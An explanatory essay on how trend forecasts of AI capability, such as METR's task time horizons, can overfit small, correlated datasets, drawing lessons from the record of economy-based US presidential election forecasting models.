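# Overfitting to few data points in trend-based forecasts of AI capabilities

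## What a trend forecast is and how a good fit can mislead

A trend forecast fits a line or curve to past measurements and extends it to a later date. Much of what people expect of AI rests on such forecasts. A well-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which METR published in March 2025, reported that the length of the tasks AI agents could finish had doubled about every seven months for six years. Extending the trend, METR predicted that in under five years agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

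Trend-based forecasts of AI capabilities usually rest on a few years of data, often from no more than a few dozen AI systems. It is easy to fit a curve closely to so little data, but the curve can follow random variation as well as the underlying trend. It then fits the existing data better than it will predict new data. Statisticians call this overfitting.

### A line through five points

Suppose someone measures a quantity at times 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gets 1, 2.2, 2.8, 4.1 and 4.9. The usual way to fit a trend is least squares, which picks the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. That line starts at 1.06 and rises by 0.97 per unit of time. The vertical gap between a point and the line is called its residual. The largest residual is 0.2, at time 2, and the line accounts for about 99% of the variation in the data, a share called R². Extended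 to time 7, the line gives 7.85.

A fourth-degree polynomial (a curve with terms up to the fourth power of time) passes through all five points exactly. Its R² is therefore 100%, but at time 7 it gives a value of about −45.

| Time | Measured | Straight line | Fourth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.06 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.03 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.00 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 3.97 | 4.1 |
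| 4 | 4.9 | 4.94 | 4.9 |
| 5 | | 5.91 | 1.5 |
| 6 | | 6.88 | −12.3 |
| 7 | | 7.85 | −45.2 |

The two fits differ in their degrees of freedom, the number of observations minus the number of quantities the forecaster estimates from them. The line needs two quantities, a starting level and a slope, which leaves three degrees of freedom, so its residuals carry some information about how widely the data scatter. The polynomial needs five quantities and leaves none. It would fit any five values exactly, so its perfect fit is not evidence of anything. Its forecast is also very sensitive to small changes in the data. If the middle measurement had been 2.9 instead of 2.8, the line's forecast for time 7 would move by 0.02 and the polynomial's by 12.6.

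Nobody would publish a forecast of −45, but the same arithmetic is harder to notice when the variables sound meaningful. In Mind Matters' *Election Models*, the economist Gary Smith recounts telling his students after the 2016 US presidential election that he could perfectly reproduce the popular vote in the last ten elections. His formula used only the high temperatures on election day in nine small cities, which he had picked because they were in small states and he liked their names. Some students began inventing theories of how weather sways voters. But the fit was perfect because the formula had ten adjustable numbers, a weight for each temperature plus a constant, to match ten elections. Any nine variables would have fit as well, provided none duplicated the others. For 1940, an election Smith had left out of the fit, the formula gives Franklin Roosevelt minus 11% of the vote, compared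 with the 55% he received.

### Judging a fit by data it has not seen

Smith's formula had zero in-sample error, which is the error on the observations used to fit it. Its out-of-sample error, the error on observations not used to fit it, revealed the formula's flaw. The five points allow a small version of the same test. A line fitted to the first four forecasts 5.0 for the fifth, which was measured at 4.9. The third-degree polynomial through the first four fits them perfectly but forecasts 7.4.

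Forecasting manuals have long recommended testing a model on data that was not used to fit it. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* suggests holding back a test set, typically about 20% of the sample and ideally at least as long as the period to forecast. One of the 32 principles in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) is not to choose a time-series model by its within-sample fit. SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016) calls choosing a model this way a common "worst practice".

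Holding out data for testing is hard when data are scarce, even for people who know they should do it. Holding out 20 per cent of ten observations leaves only two to test on, and a forecaster who wants to predict five years ahead from a six-year record can't hold out five years and still have much left to fit. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which fits curves to AI capability over time, reports in-sample error and gives the limited number of available models as the reason. That choice is understandable, but readers can't tell from the reported error whether a curve has captured the pattern or the noise.

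Even a forecaster who has avoided overfitting needs to say how uncertain the forecast is, and two ranges are commonly used for this. A confidence interval for the trend covers uncertainty about where the line lies. A prediction interval is meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability, say 95%. It has to be wider because single observations scatter around the line, even when the line is known perfectly. More data can shrink the confidence interval almost to nothing, but it can't make the prediction interval narrower than this scatter allows. Both are usually calculated on the assumption that the line has the right shape and will continue.

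### What AI forecasters extend

In AI, "model" usually means a trained system such as OpenAI's GPT-5, not a fitted curve. Forecasters extend several series of measurements of these models, some much more direct than others.

Training compute is the total computation used to develop a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. When a developer does not publish the figure, outsiders can estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that training compute for leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. They also warn that key inputs are often proprietary or hard to verify. Because compute is an input, a forecast of what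 models will be able to do must also estimate how capability changes with compute.

The most familiar measure of capability is a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. The score is normally the percentage that the model gets right. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Sarma and colleagues record a rise from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, with human experts near 90%, so scores have little room left to rise. Benchmarks saturate, which means that the best models all score so high that the test no longer separates them. On a very hard test, every early model scores zero. The period when a benchmark is useful may last only months. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, was limited mainly by the difficulty of finding benchmarks that span enough model releases.

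The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get around this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, C<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, D<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and α<sub>b</sub> governs how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to all the known scores at once: 1,324 of them, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test become comparable through others that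 took both. The units are arbitrary, so the researchers fixed one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at zero, and Epoch AI rescales the numbers again for the published index.

On the unrescaled version, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number is a simplification, since a model may be strong at code and weak at images. The number also doesn't translate directly into usefulness at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

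METR's time horizon expresses capability in a more intuitive unit, human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. The horizon is not the time the agent spends working, which is usually much less. The 80% horizon is defined the same way but requires a higher success rate, so it is shorter.

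METR estimates an AI model's time horizon in three steps. First, it pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Second, it runs the AI agent on the same tasks, about six times each, and software scores the results. Third, it fits a falling S-shaped (logistic) curve to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's results by two statisticians at UC Berkeley, reports 228 tasks in 79 families. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate. The paper emphasises that a horizon is a statistical estimate, unlike the readings behind a chart of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

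The estimate is least precise for the strongest models, because few tasks are long enough to test them. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, but had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports from this update that GPT-6 Astra and similar models now finish tasks of about a human work week.

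### Why the time-horizon chart uses a logarithmic scale

A work week is several hundred times longer than GPT-4's few minutes, so on an ordinary scale the early models would all lie flat along the bottom of the chart. METR therefore uses a logarithmic vertical scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so going from one minute to two takes up as much height as going from one hour to two. If the horizon grows exponentially, starting at H₀ and doubling every *d* months, then after *t* months it is H₀ × 2<sup>t/d</sup>. Its base-2 logarithm is log₂H₀ + *t*/*d*, which is a straight line with slope 1/*d*. A forecaster can fit this line with the same least squares method as the five points above, estimating only a starting level and a doubling time.

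Distances on a logarithmic chart represent ratios, so a small difference between two trend lines can become a large difference in forecasts when the lines are extended. METR estimated the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223. Over three years, a 196-day doubling time means the time horizon grows about 48-fold, while the ends of the interval give about 108-fold and 30-fold. The interval covers only part of the uncertainty about the trend, because METR obtains it by randomly resampling its tasks and runs. It is not a range for the next model's horizon.

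With few data points, a fit to these indicators can look better than it is, as it did with the five points. Ho and colleagues tested how well their combined capability score predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon. They fitted on about 60% of the models that had both measures, tested on the rest, and got an R² of 0.85. FrontierMath, a single benchmark of hard mathematics, reached 0.97. But it shared only about ten models with METR's data, so a 40% test set would contain about four, and the researchers caution that very high correlations are much easier to get with fewer points.

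Some published forecasts use only ten data points. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a least-squares line to the logarithms of METR's 80% horizons for the ten models, out of 32, with "gpt" in their names, and extends it from November 2025 to the end of 2030. Unlike Smith's weather formula, this line has just two parameters, both meaningful, and nominally eight degrees of freedom. But it extends a record of under seven years by another five, which a close fit alone cannot justify. All forecasts of this type raise the question of what a forecaster can conclude from a close fit to a short record.

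AI's own history offers little help with this question, because few AI forecasts can be checked yet. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Election forecasting is also short of data, and *Forecasting Japanese elections* (2026) describes an "endemic scarcity of observations" in single-country work, but every election forecast can be checked on a date known in advance. An electorate is very different from an AI industry, so the comparison concerns only what people can learn from a short series. The most useful cases are the fundamentals models of US presidential elections, which forecast the vote from the economy and other background conditions instead of polls. These models closely matched a dozen or so past elections, then missed new ones by far more than their stated error.

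## How economy-based election models fitted the past and missed new elections

Fundamentals models are based on the idea that voters reward the president's party when things have gone well and punish it when they have gone badly, which political scientists call retrospective voting. Each model is a formula that predicts the November vote share of the candidate from the president's party. It uses a few figures available by the summer of the election year, usually economic growth and often the president's approval rating. The predicted share is almost always the two-party share, which counts only votes for the Democrat and the Republican, and it does not determine who wins the Electoral College.

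### Four numbers from fifteen elections

One of the best-known formulas is the "Time for Change" model of Alan Abramowitz, a political scientist at Emory University. Campbell (2008), in *Evaluating U.S. presidential election forecasts and forecasting equations*, gives the version that best fits the fifteen elections from 1948 to 2004:

*V* = 51.1 + 0.106*A* + 0.724*G* − 5.15*T*

*V* is the percentage of the two-party vote for the president's party. *A* is the president's approval minus disapproval in June, in percentage points, and *G* is the annualized growth of real GDP in the first half of the year. *T* is 0 if the party has held the White House for one term and 1 if it has held it longer. If approval is 10 points above disapproval and the economy is growing at 3%, a party finishing its first term should get 54.4% of the vote, and a party in power longer should get 49.2%.

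Fitting four numbers to fifteen results by least squares leaves eleven degrees of freedom. The fit is close, with an adjusted R² (R² lowered to account for the number of quantities estimated) of 0.83. The standard error, roughly the typical gap between the formula and the results it was fitted to, is 2.3 percentage points. If the formula were correct and remained so, about 95% of new results would be within a little over five points of the forecast. By 2016 Abramowitz had 17 elections to fit, and he reported an adjusted R² of 0.90 in Sabato's Crystal Ball, an election newsletter.

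Most forecasters also run an out-of-sample test. They drop one election, refit the formula to the rest, predict the dropped election, and repeat this for every election. Abramowitz's model misses by 1.9 points on average in this test. The test is a better guide than the residuals, but it is still easier than a real forecast because the forecaster chose the variables after seeing all fifteen results.

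Most of these models begin in 1948 or 1952 because the opinion polls they need go back no further. The Yale economist Ray Fair uses no polls, so his series can begin in 1916. Even so, Fair (1996), in *Econometrics and Presidential Elections*, had only 20 elections. PollyVote's *Fair's presidential vote equation* gives a later version with eight coefficients. Each percentage point of growth in the election year adds 0.67 points to the vote of the president's party, each point of inflation over the term subtracts 0.72, and each quarter of strong growth adds 0.79. The other coefficients cover incumbency, the party's time in office and wars.

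### The 1992 miss and the repaired equation

Before the 1992 election, these models had an excellent reputation. The Washington Post reported that year that a model by Michael Lewis-Beck of the University of Iowa had picked the winner in 10 of the last 11 elections, and that Fair's had come within 1.1 points, on average, in the last six. *Picking a Winner, After the Fact*, a Washington Examiner article written before the 2000 vote, cites this report and objects that such records consist largely of "postdictions", results for elections that were already over when the forecaster built the model. In 1992, George H. W. Bush received 46.5% of the two-party vote, while Lewis-Beck had forecast 51.5% and Fair 55.7%.

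Fair's equation had passed two better tests, on elections held after each version was estimated. Given the true economic figures, the version he estimated after 1980 missed the 1984 result by 2.8 points, and the next version missed 1988 by 1.7. But in 1992 the equation missed by 9.8 points, again with the true figures, so a bad economic forecast did not cause the miss. The standard error was about 3 points. If the equation and that error had been right, a miss that large should have happened in fewer than one in a hundred elections.

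Fair then tried to repair the equation. He could have rescued it by assuming that most supporters of the independent candidate Ross Perot would otherwise have voted for Bush, but he chose not to. He did switch to revised economic data. With the same formula and the same elections, the revision cut the coefficient on growth by more than half, more than doubled the one on inflation, and raised the error for 1992 to 12 points. Coefficients that change this much when the data change a little are a symptom of overfitting, as with the polynomial through five points.

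Fair next searched for economic variables that fitted better. He lengthened the period for growth from two quarters to three and the period for inflation from eight quarters to fifteen, but the equation still missed 1992 badly. He then added a "good news" variable, which counts the quarters in a president's term with growth above 2.9%, a threshold he chose because it gave the best fit. Bush's was the only administration since 1916 with no such quarter. Fair also tried five versions of a variable for how long a party had held the White House and kept the one that worked best.

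The new equation had eight coefficients for 20 elections and a standard error of only 1.9 points. It gave Bill Clinton 50.1% for 1992, closer to the 53.5% he received. Fair warned that it might be "better at explaining the past than the future". He was most encouraged that the equation, when fitted only to elections up to 1960, predicted the seven elections from 1964 to 1988 with an average error of 1.4 points. However, those seven elections had already helped him decide which variables to use, so they were not fully unseen.

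The first truly unseen election was in 1996. With Fair's economic forecast from that May, his preferred equation predicted 49.5% for Clinton, a narrow defeat. Clinton won with 54.7%. Fair's four earlier equations all predicted a substantial Clinton victory. He had not adjusted them to fit Bush's defeat in 1992, so they gave a sitting president a larger advantage. One election can't prove that the adjustment was a mistake, but a forecaster who adjusts an equation to explain a single surprise should expect this kind of result.

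### Eight forecasts for Al Gore

In 2000 the economy was strong, and the forecasters were confident that Vice President Al Gore would easily win the popular vote. "It's not even going to be close," Lewis-Beck said in May (*Flaw in the Anointment*, Los Angeles Times, 2001). Seven teams presented forecasts at the American Political Science Association around Labor Day. *Taking Stock of the Forecasts of the 2000 Presidential Election* (Campbell, 2001) lists them with their errors, along with Fair's October forecast. Gore's actual share was about 50.3%.

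| Forecaster | Forecast for Gore (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 50.8 | 0.5 |
| Campbell | 52.8 | 2.5 |
| Abramowitz | 53.2 | 2.9 |
| Norpoth | 55.0 | 4.7 |
| Wlezien and Erikson | 55.2 | 4.9 |
| Lewis-Beck and Tien | 55.4 (56.9 by their own account) | 5.1 (6.7) |
| Holbrook | 60.3 | 10.0 |
| Lockerbie | 60.3 | 10.0 |

The sources disagree about the row for Lewis-Beck and Tien. Their own paper, *Modeling the Future* (2001), gives their forecast as 56.9%, as does the Los Angeles Times. Lockerbie's figure is his corrected one, which he gave after fixing a mistake in the forecast he had released.

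All eight forecasts were too high. The models share much of their data and theory, so their errors did not cancel, and the average of the eight was about five points off. A guess of 50% would have been more accurate than any of them, including Fair's. Abramowitz and Holbrook both used presidential approval, the economy and the incumbent party's time in office, but they measured the first two differently and their forecasts were seven points apart. Holbrook's economic measure was a survey index of people's satisfaction with their finances, which reached a record high in the summer of 2000. His forecast therefore depended on a relation seen at lower values still holding at that level.

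Still, Campbell notes that three of the models (his own, Abramowitz's, and Wlezien and Erikson's) had each made larger out-of-sample errors in two or three earlier elections. A reader who judged the models by those errors instead of the standard error of the fit would have been less surprised.

When Lewis-Beck and Tien added 2000 to their model's data, its three coefficients hardly moved, going from 1.83, 0.16 and 0.14 to 1.81, 0.14 and 0.14. They took this as a reason to hesitate before declaring the model invalid. But adding a thirteenth election to twelve need not change these coefficients much, even if the result is far from the forecast, because much of the miss can go into the constant and the standard error. Stable coefficients are reassuring about the estimated effect of growth or popularity, but a forecaster can't use them to judge how far off the next forecast may be.

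### Why thirteen elections could not explain the miss

The forecasters offered many explanations for the 2000 result, and the Los Angeles Times observed that they did not all agree. Abramowitz blamed fatigue with Clinton's scandals and the votes Ralph Nader took from Gore. Holbrook thought voters had given the economy less weight than usual and had heard bad news about petrol prices and the stock market. Lewis-Beck and Tien called the result a random shock. Wlezien suggested that Gore's platform was too liberal.

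Campbell's article considers five possible causes. One is that 2000 was an open-seat election, meaning the sitting president was not running. Voters may give a successor only part of the credit for the president's record. This explanation is plausible and has some historical support. Campbell's 2008 paper counts 34 elections since 1868, leaving out 1912. The winner got less than 51.5% of the two-party vote in six of the 13 open-seat elections, compared with three of the 21 in which the president ran.

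To use this idea, however, a forecaster needs to know how much of the credit a successor gets. Of the 13 elections from 1948 to 1996, only 1952, 1960, 1968 and 1988 had open seats. A model with a separate constant, growth effect and approval effect for open-seat elections would have to estimate three quantities from those four elections, so it would probably fit well even if the idea were wrong. Campbell acknowledged in 2001 that there were too few cases for reliable estimates.

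By 2008 there had been five open-seat elections, still too few to estimate how much credit successors get, so Campbell assumed they get half. This lowered the standard error of his model from 1.80 to 1.68 points and that of Abramowitz's from 2.29 to 2.20, but it raised the largest out-of-sample error of Abramowitz's model from 5.3 to 5.7 points. These gains are too small to show that half is a better figure than a third or two-thirds.

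Campbell's second suggestion was diminishing returns. A rise in growth from 2% to 3% may win more votes than a rise from 5% to 6%, in which case a straight line will overestimate the vote for the president's party in a boom. To test this, a forecaster needs several elections held in booms, but only three of the 13 elections from 1948 to 1996 had stronger second-quarter growth than 2000. A forecaster who added a bend to the line after 2000 would be relying heavily on the election the bend was meant to explain.

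A third possibility was that some models had misjudged how tired voters become of a party after eight years. The fourth was that the economy slowed after the forecasters made their predictions, with growth falling from 5.6% in the second quarter to 2.2% in the third. Campbell's own figures don't support this explanation much. From 1948 to 1996, the vote correlated more strongly with second-quarter growth (0.64) than with third-quarter growth (0.46), where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But with only 13 elections, chance could easily produce such a gap. Finally, Campbell thought that Gore had campaigned badly by not taking credit for the economy, a mistake that no model could have anticipated.

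One or more of these explanations may be correct. But they all account for a single miss, and each would change the next forecast differently.

### 2008 and the financial crisis

The next open-seat election came in 2008. Campbell's model combines second-quarter growth with a poll of voting intentions from early September. Its original form has three estimated quantities and fitted fifteen elections with an adjusted R² of 0.90 and a standard error of 1.8 points. Campbell reports in *The 2008 Campaign and the Forecasts Derailed* that the model predicted 52.7% of the vote for John McCain, the candidate of the president's party. McCain received 46.5%, 6.2 points less.

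Campbell describes this error as more than twice the model's average. It was about four times the average out-of-sample error in his paper from earlier that year, which was about 1.5 points. Giving McCain only half the credit for the economy would not have helped, since Campbell's published equation, with the September figures, gives 52.8% at full credit and 52.1% at half.

Campbell attributed the error to the financial crisis. Lehman Brothers and other large financial firms were in or near bankruptcy within days of the forecast, the stock market lost about a quarter of its value in a month, and McCain fell about seven points in the polls. This is a better explanation than most of those for 2000, because the polls recorded the drop as it happened. Campbell wrote that the model assumes a normal election and that this was not one. That is a fair defense of the equation, but people using the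 forecast needed to know how likely an abnormal election was. They could not learn this from the standard error, because none of the fifteen elections used to calculate it had included a crash of this kind in the final two months.

Another model did better in 2008. In January, Helmut Norpoth of Stony Brook University used results from the New Hampshire primary to forecast that Barack Obama would win 50.1% of the vote. Obama won 53.5%, which was 3.4 points above the forecast. The model's stated standard error was 2.5 points. Campbell attributed such successes largely to luck, since no model had predicted the crisis.

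### Silver's audit of 58 forecasts

In March 2012 Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, compared 58 published forecasts for the five elections from 1992 to 2008 with the results. He concluded that fundamentals models had "almost no predictive power at all". The American Prospect quotes him as noting that some of the models were said to explain as much as 90% of voting results. According to Angry Bear's *Silver vs Academic Election Forecasters*, Silver's comparison gave an R² of 0.0371, which means the forecasts accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the new results.

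Silver also found that 18 of the 58 results fell outside the forecaster's own 95% interval, when about three should have. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast intervals, was therefore 69% instead of 95%. Errors were about twice as large as the stated margins of error implied.

The finding about intervals is stronger than the one about predictive power. The 58 forecasts cover only five elections, so one election can dominate an R², and in 2000 most forecasts were very high while the result was close to even. Silver also pooled strong models with weak ones. *Dickinson and Silver Take Two* (2012), a reply on a Middlebury College blog, argues instead that political scientists build these models mainly to test explanations of how people vote, and that a miss such as 2000 can teach them more than a success.

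### The case for the models

Plain Blog About Politics' *Fun With Forecast Models* (2012) averaged the three models with the best records in Silver's collection, by Abramowitz, by Wlezien and Erikson, and by the economist Douglas Hibbs. The average was within 1.7 points of the result in 1992, 1996, 2004 and 2008, but 4.1 points too high in 2000. This is a respectable record for forecasts made months ahead, though the blog acknowledges that it picked the three knowing how they had done. The three also overestimated the president's party in all five elections, which suggests a shared bias. The Washington Examiner had earlier compared this sort of selection to mutual funds, where the failures close and drop out of the average. Lewis-Beck and his co-authors, for instance, used a different model in 1988, 1992 and 1996.

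In his 2008 reply to critics, Campbell argued that forecasts should be judged by the size of their error, not simply as right or wrong. The forecasters of 2000 had predicted the popular vote, which Gore did win. Campbell proposed three yardsticks based on elections since 1948. Guessing a tie, or the average past vote, misses by about 4.5 points, polls taken around Labor Day miss by 4.0, and polls taken just before the election miss by 2.3. By these standards, Fair's forecast for 2000 was quite accurate, Campbell's and Abramowitz's were reasonably accurate, and the other five were very inaccurate. This usefully corrects critics who called the whole field a fiasco, but most of that year's models still did worse than a guess usually does.

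Campbell also rejected the charge that the models are mere data-mining, a search for whatever variables happen to fit. He argued that the models have a theory behind them and that forecasters ought to learn from their mistakes. He conceded, however, that theory leaves many practical choices open, citing the seven-point gap between Abramowitz's and Holbrook's forecasts. He sensibly suggested that forecasters who revise a model could keep the old version running alongside the new one for several elections to see which does better.

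The models did well in 2016. *How Accurate Were the Political Science Forecasts of the 2016 Presidential Election?* (Sabato's Crystal Ball, 2016), Campbell's assessment of ten forecasts, including two of his own, found that five were within one point of the result and none was more than three points off. It used a count from a week after the election, which gave Hillary Clinton 50.5%. The average of the final national polls was 1.3 points off. *Nate Silver, Then and Now* (Political Wire, 2017) quotes Silver's harsh 2012 verdict beside his later criticism of reporters for ignoring fundamentals that "implied a potentially close race". Abramowitz's model did less well than its R² of 0.90 might suggest. As he later recalled in Sabato's Crystal Ball, it predicted that Donald Trump would win the popular vote by three points, but Clinton won it by two. The error in vote share was about two and a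 half points, close to what the model's standard error implied.

Several forecasts for 2024 were closer still. Fair, who has kept the same variables since the 1990s and only re-estimates their coefficients, gave Kamala Harris 49.5% in his final forecast, and she received 49.3%. Brad Lockerbie, a political scientist at East Carolina University whose model had missed by ten points in 2000, forecast 49.1%. The university's *Dr. Lockerbie's 2024 Presidential Election Forecast* reports that this was the closest of the academic forecasts in that year's special issue of the journal *PS*. About 100 days before the vote, a state-by-state model based on presidential approval and the economy gave Harris a 25% chance of winning the Electoral College, according to ICPSR's *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race* (2024).

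Tien and Lewis-Beck (2024), in *The Political Economy Model*, forecast 48% for the Democrat, with an 11-point spread around it. If the spread is symmetrical, it runs from 42.5% to 53.5%, or from a heavy defeat to a comfortable win. They appropriately concluded that the election was a horse race.

These successes deserve some credit, but both elections were close, so any forecast near 50% would have had a small error. A guess of exactly 50% would have missed the 2024 result by 0.7 points. Lewis-Beck, Kenny and colleagues (2025) still argue in *Election forecasting* that such models are accurate, give early forecasts, use few variables and are open to inspection. Their review also covers Britain, Mexico and Ghana. Applying the approach in more countries is one way to get more cases than American history provides, as long as voters in different countries respond to the economy in similar ways.

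### How many elections it takes to tell forecasters apart

Election forecasters miss in some years and succeed in others, so it can take many elections to tell which ones are good. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how many in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. They compared a hypothetical forecaster who calls the winner correctly 75% of the time with a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster is ahead with a probability of 37.5% (0.75 × 0.5), behind with a probability of 12.5%, and otherwise level with the pundit. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time needs only six elections, but one who is right 55% of the time needs 559.

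It is even harder to tell which of two skilled forecasters is better. In one simulation, the researchers treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecast as the truth and generated thousands of years of elections from it. This perfect forecast needed 21 elections to reliably score better than The Economist's on state-level probabilities, and a thousand elections were not enough when the two were scored on absolute error in electoral votes. These figures are optimistic because the simulated electorate never changes.

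It might seem that the 50 states provide 50 tests in each election. They don't, because a forecaster who is wrong about one state is often wrong about others for the same reason. Grimmer and colleagues show this with a simplified formula. Let *N* be the number of states, *T* the number of elections, σ² the variance of a single prediction's error and ρ the correlation between errors in the same election. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is then

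σ²(1 − ρ)/(*NT*) + σ²ρ/*T*

More states shrink the first term but leave the second untouched. Only more elections can reduce that one.

The same reasoning applies to Silver's audit, where different forecasters often missed the same election. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, his 58 forecasts of five elections would carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and adding more forecasters for those elections could not raise that above ten. This is far too few to rank the models, and also too few to conclude firmly that they had no predictive power.

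But it may be enough to show that the stated errors were too small. About 31% of the forecasts fell outside their 95% intervals, which corresponds to roughly three misses in nine independent forecasts. With correct intervals, three or more misses in nine would occur less than 1% of the time. This calculation is rough and depends on how correlated the forecasts are assumed to be. Grimmer and colleagues also argue that the published intervals of current election forecasts should be much wider, because they leave out several sources of error, including uncertainty about which model is correct.

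## How many independent observations an AI trend contains

Silver's 58 election forecasts carried about as much information as nine independent ones, because forecasters tend to be wrong about the same elections. AI trends also contain fewer independent observations than data points. METR estimates each model's time horizon from about a thousand runs, but the runs all use the same couple of hundred tasks. The trend line is then fitted to fewer than twenty models, most of them from two companies.

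### The models on the trend line

By the end of 2025, METR had estimated time horizons for 33 models. It fits the trend only to models that set a record when they came out, of which it counted 17. In January 2026 it released a revised measure, Time Horizon 1.1, with new estimates for 14 models, 11 of them record-setters. It kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which could not run in the test setup without major changes, so the revised long-run trend has about 14 points. METR's first estimate of a faster trend, starting in 2024, used about six points. Later models have supported the faster rate, but a line through six points leaves only four degrees of freedom, even if the points are independent.

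The residuals have to be independent. Successive horizons will be similar because they lie near the same rising line, and this is not a problem. It would be a problem if one model lying above the line made the next one more likely to lie above it too.

The data points in an AI trend are probably not independent. METR listed twelve models when it published its revised estimates, six from Anthropic and five from OpenAI. A developer usually builds a new model with much of the data, code and know-how that went into the last one, and rivals pick up successful methods quickly. One good idea can therefore improve the results of several successive models.

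Fitting only record-setters makes neighbouring points more dependent on each other. Each point has to be higher than the one before, and a straight line tends to fit a steadily rising series well. A measurement that is high by chance also counts as a record, and the next model has to beat it to be included in the fit.

This selection can't explain the whole trend, though. METR found 17 records among the 33 measured horizons. If there had been no progress and the horizons differed only by chance, we would expect about four, because the first is always a record, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of being one, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on.

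Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the related ones at hand. The simplest formula is for an average. If *n* values are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/*n*. If instead each value has a correlation of *r* with the next, *r*² with the one after that, and so on, the variance of the average is larger, by a factor that approaches (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*) in a long series. The effective sample size is therefore

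*n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

With 14 points and *r* = 0.6, the effective sample size is 14 × 0.4/1.6 = 3.5. The 0.6 is only an illustration, and 14 points are too few to estimate *r* precisely, since the standard error is roughly 1/√14, or 0.27. The effective sample size would be 7.5 at *r* = 0.3 and 1.6 at *r* = 0.8.

The formula somewhat understates the number of independent observations in a short trend when the goal is to estimate a slope rather than an average. For 14 evenly spaced points with *r* = 0.6, the variance of the slope is about 2.5 times what it would be with independent errors, and the standard error is about 1.6 times as large. The 14 points are therefore equivalent to between five and six independent ones. METR's interval for the long-run doubling time omits this added uncertainty, because resampling the tasks and runs keeps the models fixed.

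The long-run trend covers such a wide range that errors in individual points have little effect on its estimated growth rate. In a METR note from January 2026, one of the original study's main authors argued that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. From three seconds to the 4 hours 49 minutes that METR first estimated for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 12.5 doublings, and from half a second it is about 15. A factor-of-two error at either end changes the total by only one doubling. A single year at the long-run rate contains fewer than two doublings, so the same error could change a one-year estimate of the rate by more than half. Six years of noisy points can therefore give a usable growth rate even when one year of equally noisy points is too short.

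### The tasks behind each point

METR's suite began with 170 tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, drew them from HCAST and RE-Bench, which cover software engineering and research, and from SWAA, a set of much shorter software tasks that even models from before 2023 could attempt. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human completion time of another 53, usually because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

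The resulting 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. If every model either passed or failed all the tasks in a family, the suite would contain at most 79 independent tests. METR gives large families less weight for this reason. The standard fit otherwise treats every run as independent. Nguyen and Fithian call this assumption "certainly wrong", but add that the fitted curves may still be right.

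Repeated runs of the same task also add less information than their number suggests, because a second run usually has the same result as the first. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on each run of the mixed tasks, two runs of the same task have a correlation of about 0.67, and six runs of one task provide about as much information as 1.4 runs of different tasks.

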